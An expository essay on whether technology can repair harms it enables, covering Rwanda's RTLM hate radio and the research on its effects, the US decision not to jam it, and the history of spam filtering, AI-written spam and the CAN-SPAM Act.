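FM radio did more than television to ease the scarcity of frequencies. An international plan that took effect in 1950 left Germany with few medium-wave frequencies, so its broadcasters moved quickly to FM, which had room for many more local stations. The added capacity made it harder to justify limiting who could broadcast, but it did not make stations more truthful. Radio propaganda also continued after newer technologies arrived. In 1994 a radio station in Rwanda encouraged its listeners to kill their neighbours, and research from the years after the Yugoslav wars found that Serbian public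 radio, heard across the border, increased nationalism in Croatia.

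## Hate radio in Rwanda and the broadcasts that followed

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a genocide that killed at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority in about 100 days. During the killing, the private station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) told listeners that the Tutsi were the enemy and called for their extermination. Researchers have estimated how much the broadcasts increased participation in the violence, which nobody can do for Reformation pamphlets. The United States had an aircraft that could have jammed the station but decided not to send it.

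### RTLM and its owners

Rwanda was at war when RTLM went on the air in July 1993. The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of mainly Tutsi refugees, had invaded from Uganda in 1990. In August 1993, President Juvénal Habyarimana signed an agreement to share power with the RPF. Hutu hardliners opposed the agreement, and some of them had founded RTLM.

Before RTLM, the government's Radio Rwanda had been the country's only station. RTLM was private but not independent of the government. *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming* (Metzl, 1997) lists among RTLM's backers the president's financial adviser, Félicien Kabuga, who chaired the board, and the minister of transport and communications. Another founder, Ferdinand Nahimana, had directed the agency that regulated the media.

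RTLM played popular music, took listeners' calls and passed on gossip, and soon became the most popular station in the country. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) draws on court findings to describe how the station's content changed. At first its presenters treated Tutsi civilians as allies of the rebels and often called them *inyenzi*, or cockroaches. After unknown attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane on 6 April 1994 and extremists took over the government, the presenters openly called for killing. They named people to attack and read out the number plates of cars people were trying to escape in.

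An RTLM broadcast could decide whether someone lived. Metzl describes a journalist who phoned the station repeatedly after it named him, begging for a retraction. The station broadcast one, and he survived. In another case, captors released a car mechanic after RTLM asked them to.

### Hills, reception and participation

In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used Rwanda's hills as a natural experiment. RTLM had one transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a weaker one in Kigali, the capital. He used the terrain to estimate how much of each of 1,065 villages could receive the station, a method similar to that of the studies of Nazi radio and Father Coughlin.

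He measured participation by counting prosecutions in the *gacaca* courts, local courts that the government set up in 2001 to try genocide suspects. These courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 for individual violence. RTLM's founders had probably placed the transmitters where they expected a friendly audience, so he compared villages only within the same commune, a small administrative district. He also allowed for altitude and distance from the transmitter.

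Villages with full RTLM reception had 62 to 69 per cent more people prosecuted than similar villages with none. Reception of Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme, made no clear difference. The effect therefore seems to come from RTLM's programmes and not from having a radio signal. Because prosecutions might not reflect actual violence, Yanagizawa-Drott also checked a household survey from 1999 and 2000. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children, mostly sons, which is consistent with the killers mainly targeting males.

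Militia violence was also higher in villages whose neighbours within 10 kilometres could receive RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that militia members who heard the station recruited in nearby villages or joined attacks there. He found no such spillover for individual violence.

Combining these effects, he attributes about 51,000 participants to RTLM, or 10 per cent of the total. The station accounted for 29 per cent of militia participation, about 22,000 people, roughly 16,000 of them through the spillover. It accounted for only 6.5 per cent of participation in individual violence. He also gives a rough figure of 50,000 deaths, but this assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative.

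The broadcasts had less effect where more Hutu heads of household had been to primary school. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks this may be because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers, in which case an older medium gave some protection against a newer one.

### What perpetrators said about the radio

The political scientist Scott Straus was more sceptical of radio's importance. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* reports his 2002 survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, selected at random in 15 prisons. About 85 per cent of those who answered the question said the radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that officials, other local leaders or groups of violent men had recruited them in person. The prisoners may have lied, but their denials are more credible because blaming the radio would have given them a convenient excuse.

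Straus also points out that most of the killing was over by early May, while most of the extreme broadcasts on record date from mid-May or later. This is weaker evidence, because only four of the 34 broadcasts for which the tribunal produced transcripts are known to come from the first month. But he too thinks the radio had some effect, by prompting particular attacks, especially around Kigali, and by showing listeners that the hardliners were in charge.

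The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Suppose RTLM persuades a militia leader, who drives to the next village and recruits 20 men. Those men can truthfully say a person recruited them, although the attack would not have happened without the broadcast. Straus found that the minority who said radio had incited them were more likely to have led attacks, which fits this explanation. But they may have listened to RTLM because they were already extreme. Straus's *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) still describes the effects as "marginal and conditional", five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's study appeared.

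Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, questions whether reception in a village shows how much its people listened. Rwandans carried radios to work, met at places with a good signal and repeated what they had heard. One militia member spent his mornings listening to RTLM on the roof of his shop, then told his neighbours the news.

Danning then tested whether reception helped predict participation. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages and used it to predict the rest, repeating this with 100 random divisions of the data. The model correctly picked which of two villages had more participants 64.4 per cent of the time with the reception data and 64.5 per cent without it. He also reports that the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing when she compared whole communes.

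These criticisms weaken the estimate but do not overturn it. If people in villages without a signal walked uphill to listen, the difference between villages with and without reception would shrink, and the study would understate RTLM's direct effect. A real but modest effect can also improve predictions only slightly, especially when just 104 of the 1,065 villages had reception across at least half their area. Comparing whole communes reintroduces possible bias from RTLM's choice of transmitter sites.

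The spillover is less certain. Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledges that errors in measuring a village's own reception could create a false spillover from its neighbours. He calculated that such errors would probably produce a coefficient of about 0.16, far below his estimate of 2.04. But the range of uncertainty around 2.04 extends down to 0.53, so militias may have recruited far fewer than 16,000 people through the spillover. RTLM probably increased participation, but 10 per cent is a rough figure, and most perpetrators would probably have taken part without the broadcasts.

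### The decision not to jam RTLM

The most suitable defensive tool was Commando Solo, a military aircraft that could jam radio stations and broadcast its own messages on their frequencies. The US Air Force had six and had used the type in the Gulf War. In early May 1994 the U.S. Committee for Refugees, a humanitarian group, publicly asked the US government to jam RTLM. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, also called for jamming. Senator Edward Kennedy asked for the same in his *Letter to The Honorable Warren Christopher, Secretary of State* (1994).

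The Pentagon had already advised against jamming. In a memo to the White House on 5 May, its third-ranking official, Frank Wisner, called jamming "ineffective and expensive" and suggested helping the relief effort instead (summarised in Ferroggiaro, 2001, *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994*). The Independent's *America 'in touch with genocide suspect' as UN force left Rwanda* adds that he cited the mountainous terrain and the danger to a slow aircraft.

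A memo of 9 June, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Support for Humanitarian Efforts in Rwanda* (1994), sets out the objections more fully:

- **Cost:** Commando Solo cost about $8,500 an hour and would have to jam RTLM around the clock until the massacres ended.
- **Safety:** The aircraft had little protection and needed a fairly secure area in which to fly.
- **Law:** Government lawyers thought that jamming by the United States alone would violate international agreements on radio transmission. Acting through the UN would probably require a mandate under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Security Council to authorise force.
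- **Neutrality:** Whoever jammed the station would appear to be taking sides.

At $8,500 an hour, continuous jamming would have cost $204,000 a day, or about $14 million from 5 May to mid-July. In July the State Department was passing $19 million to the UN as part of the relief effort, so the cost was affordable if officials thought jamming would work. The terrain made jamming difficult, but an aircraft can reach many valleys that a ground transmitter cannot.

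The legal objection was also easier to overcome than it seemed. On 22 June, while RTLM was still broadcasting, the Security Council gave a French-led force a Chapter VII mandate to protect civilians in Rwanda. This showed that the Council could authorise a forceful response when a powerful member wanted one. France later said it had been willing to stop the broadcasts but could not find the transmitter. Human Rights Watch rejected that explanation.

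American officials were reluctant to intervene at all. According to Ferroggiaro, a Pentagon discussion paper of 1 May warned that an official finding of genocide could commit the government to "do something". The Clinton administration was also adopting strict new conditions for taking part in peacekeeping. Prudence Bushnell, the State Department's second-ranking official for Africa, told The Nation in *What the West Gets Wrong About the Rwandan Genocide* that she argued for jamming the broadcasts but met the objections about the law, Rwanda's hills and the cost.

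Nobody knows how many lives jamming would have saved. The Pentagon began considering it only in late April, and most of the victims were dead by early May. Yanagizawa-Drott's figure of 51,000 participants covers the whole genocide, and he notes that it does not account for other ways extremists might have mobilised people if RTLM had closed. The army had its own communications, and militias could still go from house to house. Jamming in the first days might have hindered them, but a government would have had to prepare the aircraft and its legal case before the killing began.

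In 1995 American officials were more willing to act against another anti-Tutsi station, this one near the border between Burundi and Zaire. According to Department of Defense records, staff proposed helping Burundi's government buy jamming equipment and learn to use it, if local forces could not find and destroy the transmitter. The technology had hardly changed in a year, but after Rwanda the harm from waiting was much clearer, and under this plan a local government would do the jamming.

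### Defeat, trials and speech laws

The RPF captured Kigali on 4 July 1994 and defeated the government by mid-July, which ended the genocide and RTLM's broadcasts. As with Nazi radio in 1945, an army stopped the propaganda rather than a newer medium or jamming.

The UN's International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda later tried Nahimana with Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, another RTLM founder, and Hassan Ngeze, who edited the extremist newspaper *Kangura*, in a trial known as the Media Case. In December 2003, the judges convicted all three of genocide and of inciting it. They sentenced Nahimana and Ngeze to life in prison and Barayagwiza to 35 years.

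In November 2007 the appeals judges overturned many of the convictions. They upheld Nahimana's conviction for incitement, but only because he had failed to stop RTLM's staff from making the broadcasts after 6 April 1994 or to punish them for it. They found that the station's earlier programmes had stirred up ethnic hatred, but that prosecutors had not shown that those programmes directly called for genocide. They also cleared Barayagwiza of responsibility for RTLM's broadcasts, though he remained guilty of other crimes. The final sentences were 30 years for Nahimana, 32 for Barayagwiza and 35 for Ngeze.

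Incitement to genocide is a crime even if nobody acts on it, so the convictions did not depend on how much of the violence RTLM caused. The judgment established that broadcasters can go to prison for calling for genocide, which may deter others. But the trial court ruled nine years after the killings, and the threat of prison deters only people who expect to lose power.

Rwanda's new government also restricted speech at home. A 2001 law punished "sectarianism", and a 2008 law against "genocide ideology" carried prison terms of 10 to 25 years. Amnesty International argued in *Safer to Stay Silent* (2010) that the vague wording of these laws discouraged legitimate criticism. Parliament narrowed the 2008 law in 2013 and shortened the sentences.

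The opposition politician Victoire Ingabire returned from exile in 2010 to run for president and said publicly that Rwanda should also remember Hutu victims. Courts eventually sentenced her to 15 years in prison on charges that included conspiring against the government and minimising the genocide. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled in 2017 that Rwanda had violated her freedom of expression, and the president released her the following year. In 2014 Rwanda suspended the BBC's broadcasts in Kinyarwanda, the national language, after a BBC documentary questioned the official history of the genocide.

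Rwanda has not had another station like RTLM, and its laws may be one reason. The RPF's firm control of the army, police and media is another, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Much of the harm from the laws fell on critics who had not called for violence.

### Radio for reconciliation and surrender

Rwandans also heard radio programmes intended to repair relations. In 2004 a Dutch organisation, Radio La Benevolencija, began a drama about two villages whose quarrel turns violent and whose people later try to make peace. The story never mentions Hutu or Tutsi, partly because speaking publicly about ethnicity had become risky.

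The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested the drama in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009). She randomly assigned some communities to listen to it for a year and others to a drama about health. The groups met regularly to hear the episodes on tape, so she avoided the problem Danning found in the RTLM data because she knew what they had heard.

The reconciliation drama did little to change what listeners personally believed about trauma or the causes of violence, but it did change what they thought people ought to do. They were more likely to approve of marriage between groups and to say that people should speak up when they disagree. At the end of the study, Paluck gave each community a stereo and a set of tapes to share. Communities that had heard the health drama tended to let a local official take charge of the stereo and tapes. Those that had heard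 the reconciliation drama argued more, and they chose more often to manage them together.

That is encouraging in a country where many killers said they had obeyed the authorities. But Paluck did not measure violence, and a listener who would speak up about a stereo might still obey a militia. In a later experiment in eastern Congo, she added a talk show that encouraged people to discuss a similar drama. Listeners talked more, but they also became less tolerant and less willing to help people they disliked.

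Radio has measurably affected violence in the conflict with the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda and abducted many children to fight for it. Local FM stations in central Africa broadcast messages urging its fighters to leave. Former rebels described returning home safely, and announcers explained where and how to surrender. Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes studied the campaign in *The Reach of Radio* (2020). Like Yanagizawa-Drott, they used the way terrain blocks radio signals, and they also tracked how broadcasts in each area changed over time.

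More intense broadcasting led to more defections, fewer deaths, less violence against civilians and fewer clashes with security forces. As in Rwanda, the direct audience was a small group of armed people, but these broadcasts offered them a way out of the fighting instead of permission to join it. The offer was believable because Uganda had passed an amnesty law in 2000, and peacekeepers, soldiers and aid groups received those who surrendered. If fighters had expected prison or death for surrendering, the same broadcasts would probably have persuaded far fewer of them.

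## How spam filters work and what they achieved

Spam filtering is the best example for the claim that technology can repair harm it caused. It fits Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for a successful technological fix well, partly because programmers have been improving the same basic technique since the 1990s. Programmers also adopted the best early method almost immediately, whereas the United States never sent the aircraft that could have jammed RTLM.

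Spam usually means junk email, but definitions differ on borderline cases. *A Plan for Spam* (2002), by the programmer Paul Graham, defines it as unsolicited automated email. That includes a mass mailing for a political cause, but not an email from a neighbour offering you a bicycle you want. *Spam* (2013), by the media scholar Finn Brunton, quotes a narrower definition by two researchers, which excludes mail from anyone who has a current relationship with the recipient. A shop's newsletter to its customers may therefore be spam under Graham's definition but not the narrower one. The word comes from a Monty Python sketch in which a waitress and a group of Vikings keep repeating it (Internet Society, 2017).

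### Why spam is nearly free to send

In 1978 a marketing representative of the Digital Equipment Corporation emailed an advertisement for a new computer to about 400 people on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. *Stopping Spam* (Goodman, Heckerman and Rounthwaite, 2005) calls this the first spam email.

A postal advertiser pays to print and deliver every letter. A spammer pays for a computer and a connection, and each extra copy costs almost nothing. In 2002 the lowest price Graham knew of was about $200 per million messages, or a fiftieth of a cent each. At best, 15 people in a million responded, compared with 3,000 in a million for a mailed catalogue. Each response therefore cost the spammer about

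$200 ÷ 15 = $13.

With the same response rate, a postal advertiser paying only ten cents a letter would have spent more than $6,600 per response. If each of the million recipients took one second to delete the message, they lost about 278 hours in total, none of which fell on the spammer. The link between technology and harm is much more direct here than for print and the religious wars. Dishonest advertisers existed long before email, but the cost of postage stopped them from writing to everyone.

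### The Green Card message and the first defences

The best-known early spam appeared on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, rather than in email. In April 1994 two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, used a program to post an advertisement to about 5,500 groups. They offered to help people enter the US lottery for green cards (residence permits), which anyone could enter by sending a postcard. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* explains that the program posted a separate copy to each group, so software that normally hid messages a user had already read did not recognise the repeats.

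Time's *Battle for the Soul of the Internet* (1994) reports that users sent Canter and Siegel thousands of angry messages, which repeatedly crashed the computer that handled their email, and that their internet provider closed their account after three days. But the couple said the advertisement had brought in $100,000 of business, and they promised to advertise that way again. Shaming had worked while the internet was a small community whose members cared what the others thought, but by 1994 the internet reached nearly 25 million people, and a stranger with something to sell could ignore the insults.

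The Norwegian programmer Arnt Gulbrandsen soon wrote a "cancelbot", which searched Usenet for the lawyers' mass postings and deleted them. Some users kept "kill files", lists of people whose messages they didn't want to see. Email operators refused all mail from computers on blocklists, which are shared lists of computers that have sent spam. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) reports that most blocklists updated only once an hour, so some spammers sent tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update and then moved to another. Blocklists could also block innocent people who shared a spammer's address or later took it over.

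Other early filters used rules that people wrote by hand. Graham found that blocking every message with the word "click" would catch 79.7 per cent of his spam, but also 1.2 per cent of his wanted mail. He spent about six months adding rules, and found that he could catch the last few per cent of spam only by blocking more wanted mail. Spammers also learned to misspell the obvious words. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) gives the examples "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe".

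### Filters that learn from examples

A statistical filter derives its own rules from messages people have already sorted. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) described one of the first. The program recorded which words appeared in each message, along with clues such as the share of symbols in the subject line and whether the sender had a university address. It kept the 500 features that best separated junk from wanted mail. It then used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how likely each new message was to be junk.

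The filter blocked a message only if this probability was above 99.9 per cent. That threshold reflects a judgement that losing one wanted message is as bad as receiving 999 junk messages, because out of 1,000 messages with a probability of exactly 99.9 per cent, 999 would be junk and one would be wanted.

In a trial on one person's mail, the program learned from 2,593 messages and then sorted the 222 that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and wrongly blocked 3 of the 177 wanted ones. Those three were unimportant (two news stories and a piece of spam that someone had forwarded), but later mistakes could have been more serious.

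Graham made the method popular four years later, before he had read the earlier research. His filter had four steps:

1. Collect about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 wanted ones, and split them into words. Include the headers, which record the sender and the route.
2. Give each word a score, p, which estimates the probability that a message containing it is spam.
3. When a new message arrives, pick the 15 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5. A word that the filter has never seen gets a score of 0.4.
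4. Combine the 15 scores into one probability, P, and treat the message as spam if P is above 0.9.

A made-up word shows how the scoring works. Suppose it occurs 380 times in the spam and 10 times in the wanted mail. Graham counted every occurrence in wanted mail twice, to make the filter more cautious. The two rates are therefore 380 ÷ 4,000 = 0.095 and 20 ÷ 4,000 = 0.005, and the word's score is

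0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.005) = 0.95.

Graham limited all scores to between 0.01 and 0.99, so no word could count as absolute proof. The rule for combining them is

P = Πp ÷ (Πp + Π(1 − p)),

where Π means "multiply together". For a message with three words that score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20:

- Πp = 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.1881
- Π(1 − p) = 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0004
- P = 0.1881 ÷ (0.1881 + 0.0004) ≈ 0.998

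The third word suggests that the message is wanted, but the other two easily outweigh it.

The rule assumes that words occur independently within spam, and also within wanted mail. If a message is spam, finding "money" in it should not change the chance that it also contains "back". In fact, sales phrases use the same words together, so the filter counts some evidence twice. If the words that score 0.99 and 0.95 always appeared together, the second would add nothing, and P should be about 0.96 instead of 0.998, but the message would still be above Graham's threshold. The assumption often makes the probability too extreme without changing the filter's decision, which helps explain why such a crude method works. Sahami and colleagues made the same assumption and did not think their probabilities were very accurate.

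The filter also assumes, before looking at any words, that a message is equally likely to be spam or not. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) states this assumption explicitly. Graham chose it because the proportion of spam in his mail changed from hour to hour.

### False positives

A false positive is a wanted message that the filter treats as spam. Even a low rate matters to people who get a lot of email. If someone receives 100 wanted messages a day and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of them, it loses

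100 × 0.001 = 0.1 messages a day,

or one about every ten days. Most of these may be newsletters, but one could be a job offer. Graham compared a filter that makes such mistakes to "an acne cure that carries a risk of death to the patient". He also pointed out that false positives become more dangerous as filters improve, because people stop checking a spam folder that is nearly always right.

The early filters were tested on different people's mail, so their results are only roughly comparable. One of them, which Graham discusses, was a 1998 filter by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin.

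| Filter | Spam caught | Wanted mail lost | Loss at 100 wanted messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahami and colleagues, 1998 trial | 80% | 1.7% | Nearly two a day |
| Pantel and Lin, 1998 | 92% | 1.16% | About one a day |
| Graham's "click" rule, 2002 | 79.7% | 1.2% | About one a day |
| Graham's statistical filter, January 2003 | 99.75% | 0.06% | About one every 15 days |

Graham thought few people had adopted the 1998 filters because their rate of false positives was high. Pantel and Lin had trained theirs on only 626 messages and ignored the headers. Graham's own false positive rate is imprecise, since it comes from five errors in about 7,740 legitimate messages. But he had published his method in enough detail for other programmers to try it on their own mail, and many immediately did. According to Brunton, Graham soon counted more than 30 such filters, including ones from Apple and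 Microsoft's MSN.

False positives do not affect everyone equally. People whose honest messages look like spam are more likely to have them blocked by the filters that keep other people's inboxes clean. One of Graham's five false positives came from someone in Egypt who had written entirely in capitals, which made the message resemble a Nigerian scam. Brunton adds that filters make silence harder to interpret, since a sender who gets no answer can't tell whether the other person is ignoring the message or never saw it.

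### How spammers adapted

Graham hoped that statistical filters would keep up with spammers automatically. A misspelling like "V1agra" gets past a rule that looks for the correct spelling, but a filter that learns from examples soon gives the misspelling a high spam score, because it almost never appears in legitimate email.

Padding a message with innocent words was a better countermove. In the three-word example, adding two words that each score 0.05 would cut P from 0.998 to about 0.57, well below Graham's threshold. But it is hard for spammers to know which words to add. One spam reached Graham because it happened to mention programming languages and the name of a friend, but the same words would not have helped it reach most people. He wanted every user to have a personal filter so that spammers could not test their messages against a single target.

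Large mail providers instead pooled information from many users. This gave spammers a single filter to defeat. Goodman and colleagues describe how spammers opened Hotmail accounts and sent themselves test messages until one got through. But Hotmail could learn from far more mail than any individual could. By 2007 more than 100,000 volunteers a day were labelling messages for it as spam or wanted mail, and newer learning methods let through half as much spam as the earlier Bayesian ones.

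Hotmail's records show that spammers adapted quickly to filters. In 2003, about 5 per cent of the spam it received had letters replaced with computer codes, which a mail program displays as ordinary text. Honest senders rarely do this, so filters could easily detect it, and by 2004 spammers had stopped. Splitting words with invisible tags was harder to detect, and the share of spam that used this trick rose from 7 to 15 per cent over the same period.

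Some spammers then put their text inside images, where filters could not read it. At first they linked to images on the web. When many providers stopped displaying those, the spammers put the images in the message itself. Providers then began to recognise copies of known images, so the spammers varied each image slightly. Software that could read text in images was still too slow for busy mail servers.

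Spammers could easily disguise the content of a message, so providers also considered the sender's reputation, meaning how much spam had previously come from the same computer or domain. Authenticating senders made these records more reliable. In 2015 Google added an artificial neural network to Gmail's filter to catch spam that closely resembled wanted mail. In the Gmail blog post *The mail you want, not the spam you don't*, Somanchi (2015) explained that the filter continued to learn whenever users clicked "Report spam" or "Not spam", and could now allow for one person wanting a newsletter that another hates.

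It is unclear whether these countermoves made spam harder to filter over time. Goodman and colleagues tested old and new filters on old and new mail and found that the age of the mail made no important difference. Spammers may simply have been rotating their tricks. But filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on examples even a few weeks old, so defenders had to keep collecting new examples to maintain the same accuracy. Several clues that Sahami and colleagues chose in 1998 were useless or misleading within about a decade. For example, junk mail no longer came mostly at night, and it often had attachments.

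### Filter accuracy and AI-written messages

Gmail now blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. Phishing messages impersonate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money, and malware is harmful software. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* reported some years ago that spam made up 50 to 70 per cent of the messages Gmail received. At those rates, someone with 100 wanted messages a day would also be sent 100 to 233 spam messages. A filter that blocks 99.9 per cent of them would let one through every four to ten days.

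Somanchi reported in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1 per cent of the average Gmail inbox and that less than 0.05 per cent of wanted mail went to the spam folder. At that rate, the filter would misfile at most one message every 20 days, on average, for someone who receives 100 wanted messages a day.

Google has since added a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024) says that this model alone blocks 20 per cent more spam than before. Since Gmail already blocked nearly all spam, the figure probably refers to the small part that earlier filters missed. Users also reported 35 per cent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. That is encouraging, though users can report only the scams they recognise.

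Spammers use language models too. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected. They calibrated their detection methods on emails from before the launch of ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written. By April 2025, AI had written at least 51 per cent of the spam in the sample. The figure was 14 per cent for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as, say, a manager or supplier to obtain a payment.

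Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) notes that the AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes. Attackers also seemed to be testing several versions of a message to see which worked best. But Hao told Columbia Engineering that the attackers were mostly improving their writing and had not changed their strategies. Asaf Cidon, another of the researchers, said in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that nobody should worry about AI-generated spam as long as it remained text. The study included only emails that Barracuda had detected, so it shows that filters can still catch some AI-written spam, but it could not count the messages that escaped.

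Laboratory results are more worrying. When researchers had a language model reword spam, up to 73.7 per cent of it got past SpamAssassin, a free filter that combines hand-written rules with Bayesian scoring. Replacing words using a dictionary fooled it at most 0.4 per cent of the time. The rewording cost 0.17 cents per message, more than eight times Graham's 2002 figure for sending one, so a spammer who rewrote every copy separately would lose some of email's cost advantage. Large providers are probably harder to fool because they also check who sent the message and what other users have reported.

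AI-written phishing can also work on the people who receive it. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared phishing messages written by people with ones written by a language model, in a field study at a large educational organisation. Both kinds appeared to come from inside the organisation, and recipients opened them, clicked on links and entered their details at similar rates for each. Good spelling is therefore no longer much evidence that a message is genuine, and a criminal who writes poor English can now produce a convincing message to an English-speaking company.

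*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two language models on 3,300 real emails and 19,800 synthetic variants. The models detected phishing well without special training, but had trouble separating spam from legitimate mail, partly because people disagree about what counts as spam. Two of Graham's false positives were newsletters from shops he had used. He had never asked for them, but he had not been deleting them as spam. Even a better model can't classify a message correctly for everyone if recipients want it handled differently.

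### Readers and senders

Filtering made spam a minor problem for most readers. Goodman and colleagues concluded in 2007 that spam annoyed most users but no longer threatened their use of email. This success was larger and better measured than any that later technology achieved against religious polemic or radio propaganda, and most of the visible improvement came from filters, a defensive tool.

Filters did not change the basic economics of sending email. Graham expected filters to make spam so unprofitable that spammers would eventually stop. Blocking 95 per cent of messages makes reaching the same number of people 20 times as expensive, which raises the cost of each response in his example from $13 to about $267. Few honest businesses could afford that, but a spammer can compensate by sending more messages, finding a cheaper way to send them or taking more money from each victim. Spammers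 rented other people's infected computers, which one supplier offered in the 2000s for $3 a month each.

Brunton argues that Graham both won and lost. Filters, along with new laws, destroyed the spam business as it existed in 2002, when many senders were marketers who claimed that people had agreed to receive their mail. The spammers who remained had to become more deceptive and find more lucrative crimes. For the people they still reached, the likely loss was now a password or a bank balance rather than the second it took to delete an advertisement.

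Spammers kept sending spam, and Gmail alone blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. Providers have to keep paying for the computers and staff that block it, and if one switched off its filter, its users would immediately start receiving spam again.

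## Laws, banks and large mail providers against spam

Filters were not the only defence against spam. Legislators restricted it, internet companies cut off the computers that controlled it, and card networks closed the accounts of the sellers who paid for it. Later, the largest mail providers began refusing bulk mail from senders who did not prove who they were. On the whole, American law made little difference, but the other measures had more effect, so filters do not deserve all the credit for cleaner inboxes.

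### The CAN-SPAM Act

By 2003, 36 US states had passed laws against spam, according to Coyne's history in Issues in Science and Technology, *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*. Twenty-two of them required advertisers to put a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, which even a very simple filter could recognise, and 26 let recipients sue. California and Delaware went furthest with opt-in laws, which required a business to get a person's consent before sending any advertising.

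Congress replaced most of these laws with the CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect on 1 January 2004 and overrode state laws on commercial email unless they dealt with deception. Advertisers had argued that nobody could follow dozens of different rules when email crosses borders, much as AI companies now argue against state AI laws. The act lets a business email anyone until that person asks it to stop. Each message must have an accurate sender and subject line, a postal address and a working way to unsubscribe.

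Most spammers ignored the CAN-SPAM Act. MX Logic, a company that sold spam filtering, checked 10,000 random spam messages a week and found that 97 per cent broke the law in 2004, Government Technology reported. Compliance ranged from 0.54 per cent in July to 7 per cent in December, according to Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?*. InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* reports that it never reached 1 per cent in 2006.

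These numbers are a poor measure of what the law achieved, because companies that stopped sending spam in response to the act dropped out of the sample. If every law-abiding marketer had stopped, compliance among the remaining spam would have been zero. Some evidence suggests that the act did influence ordinary businesses. Chief Marketer's *FTC: Progress Being Made on Spam, Can-Spam Helps* reports that 66 per cent of unsubscribe links in commercial email did not work before the act took effect, and that a later study found 89 per cent of online retailers honoured unsubscribe requests. The two figures cover different groups of senders, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

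The amount of spam is a better test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, said in 2005 that prosecutions had deterred spammers and that consumers were getting less spam than in 2003 (FTC press release). But according to *FTC: CAN-SPAM Is Working* (Mark, 2005), the agency also admitted that better filtering might explain more of the decline than the law did. By late 2006, spammers were sending more spam than ever.

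Kigerl (2010), in *An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act*, found that the act had no observable effect on the volume of spam or on the number of messages sent from the United States. In an article for LSE (2015), Kigerl reported on 5.5 million messages from 1998 to 2013. Neither the start of the act nor the stricter rules of 2008 had an obvious effect on volume, but the monthly record of prosecutions, fines and detentions suggested some deterrence. This is plausible, since spammers have more reason to fear arrest than the mere existence of a law. But the evidence is a correlation, and police may have made arrests when spam was about to fall for other reasons.

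### Weak by design, or out of reach

Coyne argues that Congress made the law weak. It gave the FTC new duties but no extra money or staff, and did not let individual recipients sue. It also treated spam as ordinary advertising that consumers could discourage by unsubscribing, although unsubscribing does little to deter a sender who pays almost nothing per message. Congress had a stronger model in its 1991 ban on unsolicited advertising by fax, which the courts upheld because such faxes made the recipient pay for the advertisement.

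The usual reply is that no American statute could have reached the worst senders. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced one Viagra advertisement from email to delivery. A network of infected computers sent the email. Its link relied on a domain registered in Russia, a directory server in China and a web server in Brazil. A machine in Turkey took the payment details, a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and the pills came from Chennai in India. An Ohio resident with the right to sue would not have known whom to sue or in which country.

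Canada's opt-in law, which took effect in July 2014, offers a partial test. The filtering company Cloudmark reported the following year that spam sent from Canada had fallen by 37 per cent and that Canadians were receiving 29 per cent less email of all kinds. This simple before-and-after comparison suggests a strict law can change what domestic senders do. But much of the missing email was probably legitimate marketing, and Canadians still received spam from abroad.

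Coyne accepts that spam was hard to trace, and the two explanations are compatible. A better law would have restrained American marketers, who sent a good deal of the spam in 2002, but would have done much less about criminals overseas. The Viagra advertisement also shows that the reply is incomplete, because the sender was out of reach but the customer paid with a Visa card.

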